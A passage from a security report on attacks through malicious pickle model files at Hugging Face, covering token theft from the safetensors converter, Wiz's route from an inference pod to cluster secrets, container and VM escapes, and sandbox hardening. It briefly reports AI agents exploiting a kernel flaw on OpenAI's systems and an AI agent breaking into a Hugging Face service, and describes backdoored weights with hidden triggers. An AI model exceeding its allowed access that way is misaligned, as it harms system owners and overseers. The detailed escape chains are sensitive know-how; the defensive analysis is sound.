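On the real converter, an attacker could have replaced the function that saves the safetensors file. Later users would then have received weights the attacker had chosen, in pull requests from the genuine bot. *Malice in Chains* (Janus, Bonner and Wickens, 2024), a conference talk by members of HiddenLayer's team, lists this kind of lasting control as possible, but nobody demonstrated it on the live service.

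The service's design suggests that it would have worked. In the web app's code, as Hugging Face published it in March 2026, a single running program handles queued conversion requests one at a time. Hugging Face's file list shows that the web app last changed about two years earlier, so the code was probably similar at the time of the test. Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* also warns that large models may take longer because the service is busy converting other models. The script deletes its download folder after each conversion, but a function that a payload has replaced in memory stays replaced until the program restarts.

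A payload that stayed in the program could also have collected other people's tokens. To convert a private model, a user pastes their own token into the web page. The page asks for a read-only token, so a thief might not have been able to change the user's models, but could have copied any private models and data sets the token gave access to.

### What a thief could have done with the token

Ordinary users can also open pull requests on public repositories, so much of the token's value came from letting an attacker use the bot's name. They could have proposed changes to any public repository on the site while appearing to be Hugging Face's own security tool. The proposed file could have held a different model, a less accurate one, or one with a hidden trigger, such as a face-recognition model that lets a particular person through. The repository's owner would have had trouble noticing, because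 a person can't review a model's millions of numbers by eye.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by the time HiddenLayer published. Google and Microsoft had accepted its changes to some of their models. One of these, a Google image model, had 3,836,972 downloads in a month. Among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with the bot's changes had a combined 16,342,855 downloads in a month. HiddenLayer saw no sign of compromise in the Google image model and reported no real attack on the service, but it asked whether one might have gone unnoticed.

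Casey and colleagues found that, across 35,094 repositories, owners had merged only 13.9% of the service's pull requests and had left 83.5% open. The merged share was higher in 2024, at 30.6%, but still a minority. These figures don't support HiddenLayer's statement that repository owners widely accepted the bot's proposals.

Even an ignored pull request could reach users. Hugging Face documented how to load a model from a pull request before the model's owner had accepted the change. According to the bot's standard message to owners, the demonstration on the model's web page would use the new file even if they never merged it.

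Around the time of the test, Hugging Face also made unmerged files easier to load through transformers, its main library for running models. According to Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, if a user requested safetensors weights and the repository had none, the library looked for an open pull request that contained them and loaded the weights from there. If it found none, it requested a conversion from the service, waited, and used the new pull request. For public models, the library accepted these files only if the bot had opened the pull request. This check blocked files from other accounts but would not have stopped someone who had stolen the bot's token.

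### What Hugging Face changed

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give the company time to shut down or protect the service. Hugging Face seems not to have published how it responded. Casey and colleagues noticed an unusual peak of 131 conversions on March 27, 2024, and guessed that Hugging Face had just released a fixed version, but they found no firm evidence.

The service was still running in March 2026. By then, the conversion script that Hugging Face published loaded every file with `weights_only` turned on, as the auditors had recommended three years earlier. This setting would stop a payload like HiddenLayer's. It probably blocks few files that the service could otherwise convert, because the script can only convert plain dictionaries of arrays, and the restricted loader accepts those.

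The token is still in the same program as the file loader. The web app reads it from an environment variable and passes it to the function that loads the file and later opens the pull request. Judging from the code, the restricted loader is the only thing preventing a malicious file from gaining access to the bot's account. That loader has had serious flaws, so the token's safety depends on how quickly Hugging Face updates PyTorch in this service.

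Hugging Face made broader changes in 2024 after a separate leak of secrets from Spaces. SC Media reported that the company revoked the leaked tokens, introduced a key management service for the platform's secrets, and planned to replace its general read and write tokens with fine-grained ones, which permit only selected actions. A key management service protects secrets in storage, but a running program still receives a usable token. Fine-grained tokens limit what a thief can do, but they help less with this bot because it opens pull requests on other people's repositories across the site.

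### Which practices would have stopped the attack

An attacker could have abused the service by using the bot's account or by staying in the program and altering later conversions. The table shows how each practice would have affected these two attacks if Hugging Face had added only that practice to the 2024 service.

| Practice | Could a payload use the bot's account? | Could it alter later conversions? |
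|---|---|---|
| Container, as in 2024 | yes | yes |
| Virtual machine instead of the container | yes | yes |
| `weights_only` turned on | only through a flaw in the loader | only through a flaw in the loader |
| Network access to Hugging Face only | yes | yes |
| Token in a separate container | no, if the program there checks what it receives | yes |
| New container for each conversion | yes, during its own conversion | no |

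HiddenLayer reported no escape from the container and judged that most of the risk fell on the site's repositories and users rather than on Hugging Face itself. Running the same program in a stronger container would have made no difference, because everything the attacker wanted was inside it.

PyTorch already offered `weights_only` at the time of the audit, so Hugging Face could have turned it on then. With it on, an attacker would have had to exploit something like the TorchScript flaw, which existed but was not yet public, and this would have been much harder than the attack HiddenLayer carried out.

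Limiting the network would have blocked the researchers' request to an outside address. But the service needs access to Hugging Face, where the bot's token is useful. A payload could still have opened pull requests from inside the container, or published the token in a repository that the attacker could read.

Creating a new container for each conversion would have prevented a payload from altering the next user's model, but it would not have protected the token, because a payload can read and send a token within seconds of being loaded.

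HiddenLayer recommended scanning models before doing anything else with them, but the company sells a scanner, and scanners miss some malicious files. HiddenLayer's stronger conclusion was that untrusted code, even in a sandbox, should not run in the same application that provides an important service to the community.

### Separating the loader from the token

The service did two jobs that need different things. Converting a file requires opening the pickle, but no credentials. Opening a pull request requires the token, but only the finished safetensors file. Hugging Face could have given the jobs to separate programs, as follows:

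1. The web app records which repository the user named.
2. A download program copies the model file and a small configuration file from that repository, without opening the pickle. For a public model, it needs no token.
3. The service starts a new container with no token and no network connection, and gives it the two files. A program in this container, the loader, opens the pickle and writes a safetensors file.
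4. The service takes out the safetensors file and destroys the container.
5. Another program, the publisher, checks the new file and opens the pull request. It holds the bot's token and never touches the pickle.

The publisher should run in its own container. Two programs in one container often run under the same user account, and on many systems each can then read the other's environment variables.

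With this arrangement, HiddenLayer's payload would still have run in step 3, but it would have had no token to steal and no way to contact an outside server. It could still have replaced functions in the loader, but the loader would have been discarded before the next conversion. For a private model, only the download program would need the user's token, so the payload could not have taken that either.

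The separation works only if the publisher doesn't follow instructions from the loader. If the loader could choose the destination, a payload could make the publisher open a pull request on someone else's repository in the bot's name. The publisher should therefore use the repository name from step 1. It should also accept only the file names it expects, because otherwise a payload could add a file that contains code.

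The publisher also has to read a file that an attacker may have written, so it needs a strict safetensors reader. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors library used to accept extra data at the end of a file. They built valid safetensors files that were also valid ZIP archives or models in the Keras format. One program could have checked such a file and found harmless weights, while another opened it as something else. After the audit, Hugging Face fixed the library so that it rejects files with extra data at the end.

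Splitting the service would have made it somewhat slower, since each conversion would need a new container and extra copies of files that can be many gigabytes. The attacker could also still have chosen the weights in the converted file, because the loader that writes them has run the attacker's code. But those weights would have gone only to the repository that the malicious pickle came from, and an attacker who can upload files there could have published bad weights without the service.

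## The credentials Wiz reached from Hugging Face's inference service (2024)

Moving the bot's token out of the conversion container would have helped only if code in the container could not request another credential, and code on a cloud machine often can. In April 2024, six weeks after HiddenLayer's report, the cloud security company Wiz described another test at Hugging Face. Its researchers used a malicious pickle to obtain the identity of the machine running the pickle's container, then used that identity to get into the cluster of machines that ran customers' models.

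### A copy of GPT-2

Inference means running a trained model on new input. Hugging Face's Inference API did this on the company's own infrastructure, so that visitors could try a model on its web page without installing anything. Any user could upload a model, and the service would supply the software and hardware to run it.

Wiz's researchers copied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because its repository already contained the configuration files Hugging Face needed to run it. They altered the copy so that loading it would open a reverse shell, uploaded it as a private model and sent it a request. When the inference service loaded the file, the researchers got a command line inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

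According to Wiz, the service would run even models that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged as dangerous. A warning on a web page doesn't protect a server that loads model files automatically, though it may deter a person deciding whether to download one.

### From the container to the cluster

Hugging Face ran the Inference API on EKS, Amazon's hosted version of Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and each container runs inside a unit called a pod, often on its own. A central control plane assigns pods to nodes and stores secrets, the passwords and keys that pods need.

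The researchers reached the secrets in four steps:

1. From inside their pod, they queried the node's metadata service, which returned temporary credentials for the node's role in Amazon's cloud.
2. To log in to the cluster with these credentials, they needed the cluster's name. Several guesses failed, but the node's role had permission by default to list cloud machines, and a label on those machines contained the name.
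3. They used Amazon's standard command-line tool to turn the credentials into a cluster token with the permissions of a node.
4. With this token, they listed all the pods in the cluster, looked up their own and read the secrets associated with it.

The third step used a normal feature of EKS, which lets people and machines log in with their Amazon identities. As AWS's *Identity and Access Management* explains, the login token contains a signed request to Amazon. The control plane has the signature checked to identify the signer, then looks up what that identity may do in the cluster. Real nodes have to log in too, so a default cluster already recognises the node's role. Each token lasts 15 minutes, but anyone who holds the role's credentials can make another.

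It is less clear how much of other customers' data the researchers reached. Their detailed report says that the secrets allowed them to move further within the cluster and *could* have had a significant impact if an attacker had obtained them. A shorter summary by Wiz says that they did gain access to other customers' models, apps and data sets. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes one of the researchers, Hillai Ben-Sasson, as saying "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", but he was speaking about Hugging Face and two other companies together. The detailed report therefore supports the account up to the point where the researchers obtained the secrets, while the claim that they reached customers' models rests on their shorter statements.

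None of the four steps exploits a flaw in the container or the kernel, although Wiz's introduction also mentions "container escape techniques". The payload could stay in its pod and send requests over the network. Running it in a virtual machine instead of a container would have made no difference if the virtual machine could still reach the node's metadata service.

### Why a container can get its host's credentials

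A program normally needs one credential to obtain another, but the metadata service accepts the caller's network location as proof of identity. A pod's requests normally pass through the node's network connection, so they appear to come from the node.

The node needs these credentials to join the cluster and assign network addresses to pods, but pods should not usually inherit them, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* notes that the role can also, by default, download every container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) in the customer's account. Those images may well contain the company's own source code. A program that only runs a language model needs none of these permissions.

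Other clouds have similar services. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstructed an attack from the records of Microsoft's hosted Kubernetes. The attacker stole identity credentials from the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived in an inference pod. They also found that attackers' requests to the metadata service look the same as legitimate ones. A security team that relied on monitoring would probably have noticed too late, if at all, so blocking the requests is much safer.

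### Blocking the metadata service

Wiz recommended version 2 of Amazon's metadata service with a hop limit. Version 1 answers a single plain request, while version 2 requires the caller to get a session token first and include it in every later request, as AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* describes. The hop limit restricts how many steps the reply carrying the token can take across a network. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches programs running directly on the node. A pod is usually one step further away, so it never receives the token and can't get the credentials. This would have stopped Wiz's researchers at the first stage.

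The hop limit doesn't help if version 1 is still on, because version 1 requests from containers succeed whatever the limit, according to the hosting platform Convox. In 2024, Datadog Security Labs found that only 32% of Amazon cloud machines enforced version 2, up from 21% the year before.

Requiring version 2 isn't enough either, because many machines start with a limit of 2. AWS's *IMDSv2* says that Amazon Linux 2023, Amazon's operating system for cloud machines, does this so that containers can use the service. An Amazon guide quoted on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, recommends 2 for containers to avoid delays, because with a limit of 1, Amazon's programming tools wait for a reply that never comes before trying version 1. An engineer who follows that recommendation opens the route that Wiz used. Amazon's security advice for EKS is to set the limit to 1 when pods don't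 need the node's permissions. The limit also applies to the whole machine, so raising it for one pod raises it for every pod there. In March 2026, wcarlsen (2026), an engineer's blog, warned that new EKS clusters could still have this problem, depending on how the customer created them.

Even with version 2 required and a limit of 1, a pod can reach the metadata service if it uses "host networking", because it then shares the node's network connection and has no extra step to cross. AWS recommends forbidding host networking for untrusted pods. Turning the metadata service off would also prevent this access, but other parts of the cluster need it.

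Another option is a network policy, a rule that blocks traffic from pods to the metadata service's address. It can be limited to the pods that run untrusted models. But it works only if the cluster's network software enforces such rules, and it usually doesn't apply to pods with host networking. Some machines also offer the service at an IPv6 address, which a rule for the usual address wouldn't block. Datadog Security Labs suggest using a network policy as well as the hop limit, then testing both with a tool that starts a pod and tries to reach the service, which can reveal a mistake in either setting.

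### Giving each pod its own identity

Some pods need cloud permissions, for example to download a private model from storage. EKS can give such a pod its own role. Kubernetes supplies the pod with a signed token that identifies it, and Amazon exchanges the token for temporary credentials. A pod that opens untrusted models can have a role with no permissions, or no role.

AWS warns that a pod with its own identity can still inherit the permissions of the node's role. Amazon's programming tools try the pod's identity first, but a payload can ignore that order and query the metadata service directly. The pod therefore needs both its own identity and a block on that service.

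The pod's own identity is also dangerous if it has too many permissions. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test on Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI systems. The researchers deployed an AI agent, packaged as a pickle file, that requested credentials from Google's metadata service every time someone called it. The credentials belonged to an account Google created for the service. By default, this account could read everything in the customer's cloud storage for that project and download some of Google's private container images. Google now advises customers to replace this account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs.

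Kubernetes also places a token for the control plane in each pod by default. The default token allows little more than reading general information about the cluster's interface, but if the pod's account has further permissions, the payload gets those too. AWS advises customers to turn off the automatic token for programs that don't use the control plane. This is easy and removes one credential, but it would not have stopped Wiz's researchers, who made their cluster token from the node's identity.

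A payload that escapes its container can take over the node, including the node's role and the tokens of other pods running there. Restricting those pods' permissions limits the damage. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* recommends removing unneeded permissions from the helper programs that run on every node. These programs are easy to forget because they come with the cluster.

By default, an EKS control plane accepts connections from the internet, so an attacker can use a stolen cluster token from their own computer until the token expires. Companies can set rules that refuse even valid credentials if the request comes from outside their own accounts or networks. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found such rules at 55% of the organisations it studied on Amazon's cloud, up from 40% a year earlier. These rules make stolen credentials less useful, but a payload can still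 use them from inside the pod.

### The shared container registry

Wiz also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting apps. Users supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container image. Code that ran after the app started was well isolated, so the researchers put their code in the build instructions instead. The build environment could connect to an internal registry that also stored other customers' images. Because the registry did not restrict access properly, anyone who could run code during a build could download or overwrite all its images.

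An attacker on the right network could have used this to put malicious code into other people's apps without stealing a credential. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

### What the companies said about the fixes

In its own account, published alongside Wiz's report, Hugging Face acknowledged shortcomings in its "sandboxed compute environments". It said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit, significantly segmented the areas where models run, and strengthened their security. Wiz reported that the two companies had worked together on the problem, and that Hugging Face's annual penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system, was under way to check the fixes. Hugging Face had started using Wiz's products to look for unsafe cloud settings, so each company had a commercial reason to present the work as a success.

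Neither account says whether Hugging Face changed the hop limit, added a network policy or reduced the node's permissions, so outsiders can't tell how widely the fix applied. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that in July 2026, an AI agent that had broken into a different Hugging Face service also went from a container to the metadata service and then to the cluster.

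### Why Hugging Face did not ban pickle

Hugging Face wrote that it could ban pickle files, do nothing about them, or allow them and reduce the risk. It chose to allow them "for now" and said it might end support later. A ban would have made many existing models unusable on the site, since many popular repositories offered only pickle. Hugging Face also said many people use pickle for low-stakes tests, and complained that other open-source projects and large technology firms had done little to help replace it.

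Hugging Face could have let people keep sharing pickle files while refusing to run them on its own machines. That would have protected its cluster, but the Inference API was meant to let people try the models on the site, and many were available only as pickle files. Refusing only the files that the scanner flagged, or using PyTorch's restricted loader, would have blocked fewer models, but a payload that got past either check would still have reached the metadata service.

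### Serving a model keeps the payload running

A conversion service can destroy the container once the process that opened the pickle has written the new file. An inference service keeps the loaded model in memory to answer requests, perhaps for days. Destroying the container right after loading would destroy the model too, so the payload can stay active for as long as the service runs the model.

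To avoid opening a reverse shell for every check, Wiz's researchers built a version of the model whose payload replaced some of the functions that handled its answers. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a request contained a secret keyword, the service ran a command and returned the output as the model's answer.

This kind of backdoor can work even if the container can't open outgoing connections. The attacker's commands arrive as requests to the model and stolen data leaves in the replies, and an inference service has to allow both. Blocking other traffic is still worthwhile because it keeps the payload from reaching the metadata service and the control plane. But if the container holds a credential, the attacker can retrieve it through a request to the model. On a public model, the payload could also record other users' requests or change the answers they receive.

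Replacing the container regularly would not remove the backdoor, since each new container would load the same pickle and run the payload again. The service can avoid this by first converting the model to safetensors in a disposable container without credentials, and then loading only the safetensors file in the program that answers requests. This works for models that consist of arrays of numbers and use code from a library the service trusts. A model that needs other objects from the pickle would have to stay in its own sandbox, without credentials or access to the metadata service, for as long as the service runs it.

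## The NVIDIA container escapes and the choice between containers and virtual machines

HiddenLayer and Wiz both reached Hugging Face's credentials without needing to break out of a container. If a defender removes the credentials and the network connection, the sandbox holds little worth stealing, and an attacker's best remaining option is to break out of it. Code that escapes from a container takes control of the host machine and every other job and credential on it. How strong the boundary has to be depends on which flaws a payload can exploit from inside, and several of the best-known escapes need something that a model file can't supply.

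### How the NVIDIA toolkit let containers out

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs) made by NVIDIA. A container can't normally use one, because it has its own view of the machine's files and devices. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access. When someone installs the toolkit, it changes the settings of Docker, the most popular program for running containers, so that new containers start through the toolkit by default. A container then starts as follows:

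1. Docker writes a description of the container and passes it to the toolkit.
2. The toolkit adds a "hook", an instruction to run a helper program during set-up, and passes the description to runc, the program that creates the container.
3. runc prepares the container's files and starts the helper.
4. The helper, which runs on the host with administrator rights, adds the GPU's device files and libraries to the container.
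5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the program that the user wanted to run.

Step 4 is dangerous because the helper works on files chosen by whoever built the container image, before the container's main restrictions are in force.

Wiz's researchers first set out to learn whether customers who shared a GPU could access one another's models. Wiz says they dropped that question when they saw how many ways the toolkit might be attacked. In September 2024 they disclosed CVE-2024-0132, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. To support older software, the helper looked for NVIDIA libraries in a certain folder of the image and made them available elsewhere in the container. It worked out each library's location at the start and used that location later. An attacker could arrange the folder so that handling one entry made the next entry's location lead to the host's entire file system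 instead of an ordinary file. The helper then attached that file system to the container.

The container could only read the host's files this way. But the files included the socket through which programs send commands to Docker, and the read-only restriction doesn't apply to sockets, so code in the container could tell Docker to start a second container with full rights over the host. Wiz found the flaw at several cloud providers, and at some of them Wiz could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers.

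NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the company's researchers studied the patch in October 2024 and found that a crafted container could still reach the host's files. Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team with noticing the gap. NVIDIA fixed the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4 of the toolkit. According to Trend Micro, that version is still vulnerable if an administrator turns the old compatibility feature back on.

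Wiz reported another, much simpler escape, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. A different hook passed the image's environment variables to the helper. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library when it starts, and the helper started in a folder that belonged to the container. An image could therefore set that variable and include a library, which the helper would load with administrator rights on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* shows that three lines of build instructions were enough. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 and announced it on July 15, 2025. The flaw also scored 9.0, and The Hacker News quotes Wiz's estimate that it affected 37% of cloud environments. A CISA assessment in the MITRE (2025) record listed no exploitation as of July 18.

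The Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way of giving devices to containers, bypasses the code behind CVE-2024-0132. But using it could have exposed a machine to CVE-2025-23266, which in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 affected only machines that used CDI.

### What a model file can't supply

An attacker must control the container image to exploit any of the three NVIDIA flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* reproduces the official description of that flaw, which refers to a "specifically crafted container image". An engineer who opens an untrusted checkpoint normally uses their own image and adds the checkpoint as a data file. The helper finishes its work, on files the engineer chose, before the pickle runs, so a payload in the pickle could not have used any of the three flaws directly.

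A payload with administrator rights inside the container might have used CVE-2024-0132 indirectly, by rearranging the container's files. Docker keeps those changes if someone stops and restarts the container, so the helper would run again on files the attacker had arranged. Wiz doesn't describe testing this, but it would probably have worked because the attack depended on the layout of the files. Saving the used container as a new image carries the same risk. Destroying the container after one load avoids both risks.

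Some publishers supply a ready-made image, or instructions for building one, alongside the model. An engineer who uses either may also inadvertently give an attacker control of the image. Hosting services that run their customers' images face this risk constantly, and Wiz considers them the most exposed.

Three flaws in runc itself have similar limits. Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, announced them on November 5, 2025. Linux presents many of the kernel's settings as files in a folder called `/proc`, and runc is supposed to stop containers from writing to the dangerous ones. One of those settings names a program that the host runs with full rights when another program crashes. An attacker who swapped certain files at the right moment during set-up could make runc let the container write to such a setting, or write to it on the attacker's behalf.

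Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that the attacks rely on starting containers with unusual settings for attaching files, and that only people who run untrusted images are exposed. CNCF (2025), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, notes that build instructions can also contain such settings. Versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 of runc fixed all three flaws. Developers of the similar programs crun and youki were working on patches for similar flaws.

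rahalkar.dev's *Breaking Isolation Boundaries* (2026), a survey of the escapes of 2025, argues that attackers had moved from applications and individual parts of the kernel to the interfaces between a sandbox and its host. The NVIDIA and runc flaws fit that description. For someone opening a checkpoint in their own image, they are a reason to update the software and keep strangers' images away, but they don't show that a payload can get out of an ordinary container. The kernel flaws of 2026 do.

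### Kernel flaws that running code can reach

Programs use system calls to have the kernel perform tasks such as opening a file. A program in a container makes its system calls to the host's kernel, which also isolates the container. If a kernel flaw lets an ordinary program take control of the kernel, the program can usually remove the container's restrictions too. Loading a pickle can run an attacker's code, so the attacker can exploit such a flaw without a special container image.

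One example is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw that became public in April 2026. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces it to a change made in 2017. The flaw let any user write four bytes of their choice into the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. All the containers on a host share those copies, so a program in one container could alter a system program that another container, or the host, was about to run. The file on the disk stayed the same, which made the attack hard to detect afterwards. According to Bugcrowd, a security company, an AI system built by the firm Theori found the flaw in about an hour from a single prompt, and the public attack program is 732 bytes long, so it would fit unnoticed in any checkpoint.

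Another AI system found GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2011. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attack took about five seconds, worked 97% of the time and could also escape from containers. In July, an intern at the security firm STAR Labs used AI to help find another flaw in the kernel code that schedules network traffic. It was his first work on the Linux kernel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*.

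OpenAI then searched the kernel on a much larger scale. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 4, 2026) describes a single run in which AI agents confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user become administrator, and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Leong (2026) explains in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that the agents reproduced 1,724 flaws in all and built working attacks for those 948. Not all of the 948 would work from inside a container, which can't reach some parts of the kernel, and the patches will make updated machines safer. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and finding one no longer takes a rare specialist.

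Attackers have used some of these flaws. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries dated from May to July 2026. All nine have public attack code and patches, and the university marks two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as actively exploited. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to gain extra rights on the company's machines. The agents probably used the same flaw in the container escape that iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* describes. An intruder can also take over a host without any such flaw by using the host's own credentials, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

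Kernel attacks may not be common in malicious checkpoints, since none of the payloads that Kellas and colleagues listed from Hugging Face required a kernel flaw. But an attacker could easily add a public kernel attack to a pickle, and it would work on any host whose owner had not yet installed the fix.

### How much hardening a container helps

A defender can make a container stricter in several ways. The program inside can run as an ordinary user instead of as root, the administrator account. Linux's seccomp filter can block system calls the program doesn't need. A user namespace can give the container its own user accounts, so root inside the container is an unprivileged user on the host.

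These measures work well against some flaws. For two of the three runc flaws, Sarai recommends running the container as an ordinary user or in a user namespace, because the container then can't write to the dangerous settings. For the third, he recommends running runc itself without administrator rights. Bugcrowd advises blocking the interface that Copy Fail used, a little-known way for programs to use the kernel's encryption code. Opening a checkpoint doesn't require that interface, so checkpoints will still open with it blocked.

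But a filter helps only if it blocks the right call, and the defender has to choose which calls to block before anyone knows where the next flaw is. A forum post, *Dirty Frag*, describes a test of the flaw of that name, run from an ordinary user account in a Docker container with a filter on. The filter permitted every call the attack needed, and the attack gained root in under two seconds. The files that the testers then read don't clearly prove that they controlled the host rather than just the container, but the filter did fail to stop a kernel attack. GhostLock would be even harder to filter out, because it is in the code for futexes, which Python and PyTorch depend on to coordinate their threads.

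iximiuz Labs warns that user namespaces can make security worse. They reduce what root in the container can do to the host's files, but a process that is root in its own namespace can also use parts of the kernel that ordinary users normally can't reach, and some of those parts have had serious flaws. A sensible compromise is to put the container in a user namespace, run the loader as an ordinary user within it, and prevent the loader from creating its own namespaces.

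A loader only has to read files, allocate memory, run threads and write one output file, so a defender could write a much stricter system call filter for it than Docker's general-purpose one. Such a filter would probably have stopped Dirty Frag, but it takes effort to maintain because a new version of PyTorch may need a system call that the old one didn't. iximiuz Labs, which teaches people to use containers, concludes that nobody should run untrusted programs on a shared kernel any more.

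### Giving the code a different kernel

There are two common ways to keep a payload away from the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, places a substitute kernel between the container and the host. This substitute is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes a limited set of its own calls to the host. A virtual machine goes further by running a complete kernel of its own, called the guest kernel. A program called a hypervisor manages virtual machines.

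Amazon developed Firecracker, a small hypervisor for microVMs. Kata Containers runs each container or Kubernetes pod in its own virtual machine while letting engineers keep using their usual container tools.

In a virtual machine, a payload that exploits a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail gains control of only the guest kernel. E2B, which rents out Firecracker sandboxes, said Copy Fail did not affect its customers because each sandbox has its own kernel and its own in-memory copies of files, so an attacker would need a second flaw, in Firecracker, to escape. The argument is sound, though E2B has an obvious interest in making it.

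The table compares the boundaries by what a payload can attack.

| Boundary | What the payload can attack first | Result of a successful attack on a Linux kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | the host's kernel, through most system calls | control of the host |
| Hardened container | the host's kernel, through the calls that the filter permits | control of the host, if the filter permits the necessary calls |
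| gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel | usually none, because the call doesn't reach the host's kernel in its original form |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | the guest kernel | control of the guest, after which the payload still has to attack the hypervisor or the host's code for virtual devices |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured some of these differences. They installed five sandbox products with default settings on one type of Linux server. In their threat model, an operator runs untrusted code on trusted machines, which is close to the situation of someone opening a checkpoint. They ran a small data-analysis script 100 times in each sandbox and recorded which system calls the sandbox software made to the host. They also tested whether code inside could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited.

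| Product | Type | Different host system calls | Risky features reachable (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | container | 62 | 11 |
| gVisor | substitute kernel | 41 | 5 |
| microsandbox | microVM (libkrun) | 25 | 11 |
| E2B | microVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 |
| Arrakis | microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 12 |

Two of the microVMs score no better than a container in the last column, but the numbers mean different things for each type of sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and that whether an exploit works depends partly on the version of the kernel inside the sandbox. Daytona uses the host's kernel, whereas a microVM runs its own guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits one of the 11 or 12 features there has compromised only the guest.

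The figures are more useful for comparing products of the same type. Firecracker runs under a filter that permits 55 system calls, so a payload that escaped the guest into Firecracker's own process would still have few ways to attack the host. The researchers found no such filter on microsandbox. gVisor's filter permits 84 calls.

They also found that some products used very old hypervisors. Arrakis had not changed its version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, and the self-hosted version of E2B had used the same Firecracker release by default for 399 days. When researchers reported hypervisor flaws privately, the developers typically had a fix ready on the day the flaws were announced, but a fix doesn't protect customers until their product includes it. A carefully updated gVisor may well be safer than a microVM that nobody has updated for a year.

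### Escapes from virtual machines

Virtual machines have flaws too, and two serious ones became public in 2026. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), disclosed on July 6, is a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that it could let an untrusted virtual machine gain root access to its host. The discoverer's published attack code only crashes the host.

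The Januscape flaw, CVE-2026-53359, affects nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). A loader doesn't need nested virtualization, so a defender can turn it off. The setting is worth checking, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis gave code in the guest access to KVM by default.

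The other escape came from a contest that the hosting company Vercel announced on August 18, 2026, with $1 million in prizes for breaking out of its Firecracker sandboxes. Researchers at pwn.ai, which sells automated security tests, found the starting point for their attack within three days. People directed the work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis of the kernel's source code.

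The flaw was in the host's networking code rather than in the hypervisor. To save time, Linux can leave a network packet's checksum blank and attach a note of where to write it later. Yibelo explains in *PwnEscape* that a guest could attach a misleading note to its packet. The host's kernel checked and accepted the packet's header, then wrote the checksum over part of it. At first this leaked 32 bytes of the host's memory. The researchers eventually turned it into a full escape on their own test machines, and Vercel rated it the contest's only critical finding.

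PwnEscape gives a defender a second reason to remove the network from a loader. The attack requires the guest to send packets to the host, and a virtual machine without a virtual network card can't send any. A firewall rule may protect less well, because the host's kernel still has to process a packet before it can drop it. Other simulated devices also expose the host's code to attack. A payload can attack much less of that code from a guest that has only a disk to read from and a disk to write to than from one with a network card, a display and shared folders.

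Virtual machine escapes are still much rarer than container escapes. The Wisconsin list has one entry for KVM and eight for flaws that give an ordinary user root, and Google's $250,000 payment suggests how much a reliable virtual machine escape is worth. An attacker who had one would probably not put it in a public model file, where anyone could find and report it. That reasoning applies less to a large hosting service or an AI laboratory, which an attacker might consider valuable enough to risk exposing the escape. Vercel calls the microVM the standard way to run untrusted code, but also stresses that code can get out through a single forgotten network path without exploiting the hypervisor.

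### Start-up time and running costs

Containers became popular partly because virtual machines were slow to start and used a lot of memory. An ordinary container starts in well under a second and runs at almost full speed, while a full virtual machine with a standard operating system can take several seconds to a minute or more to start.

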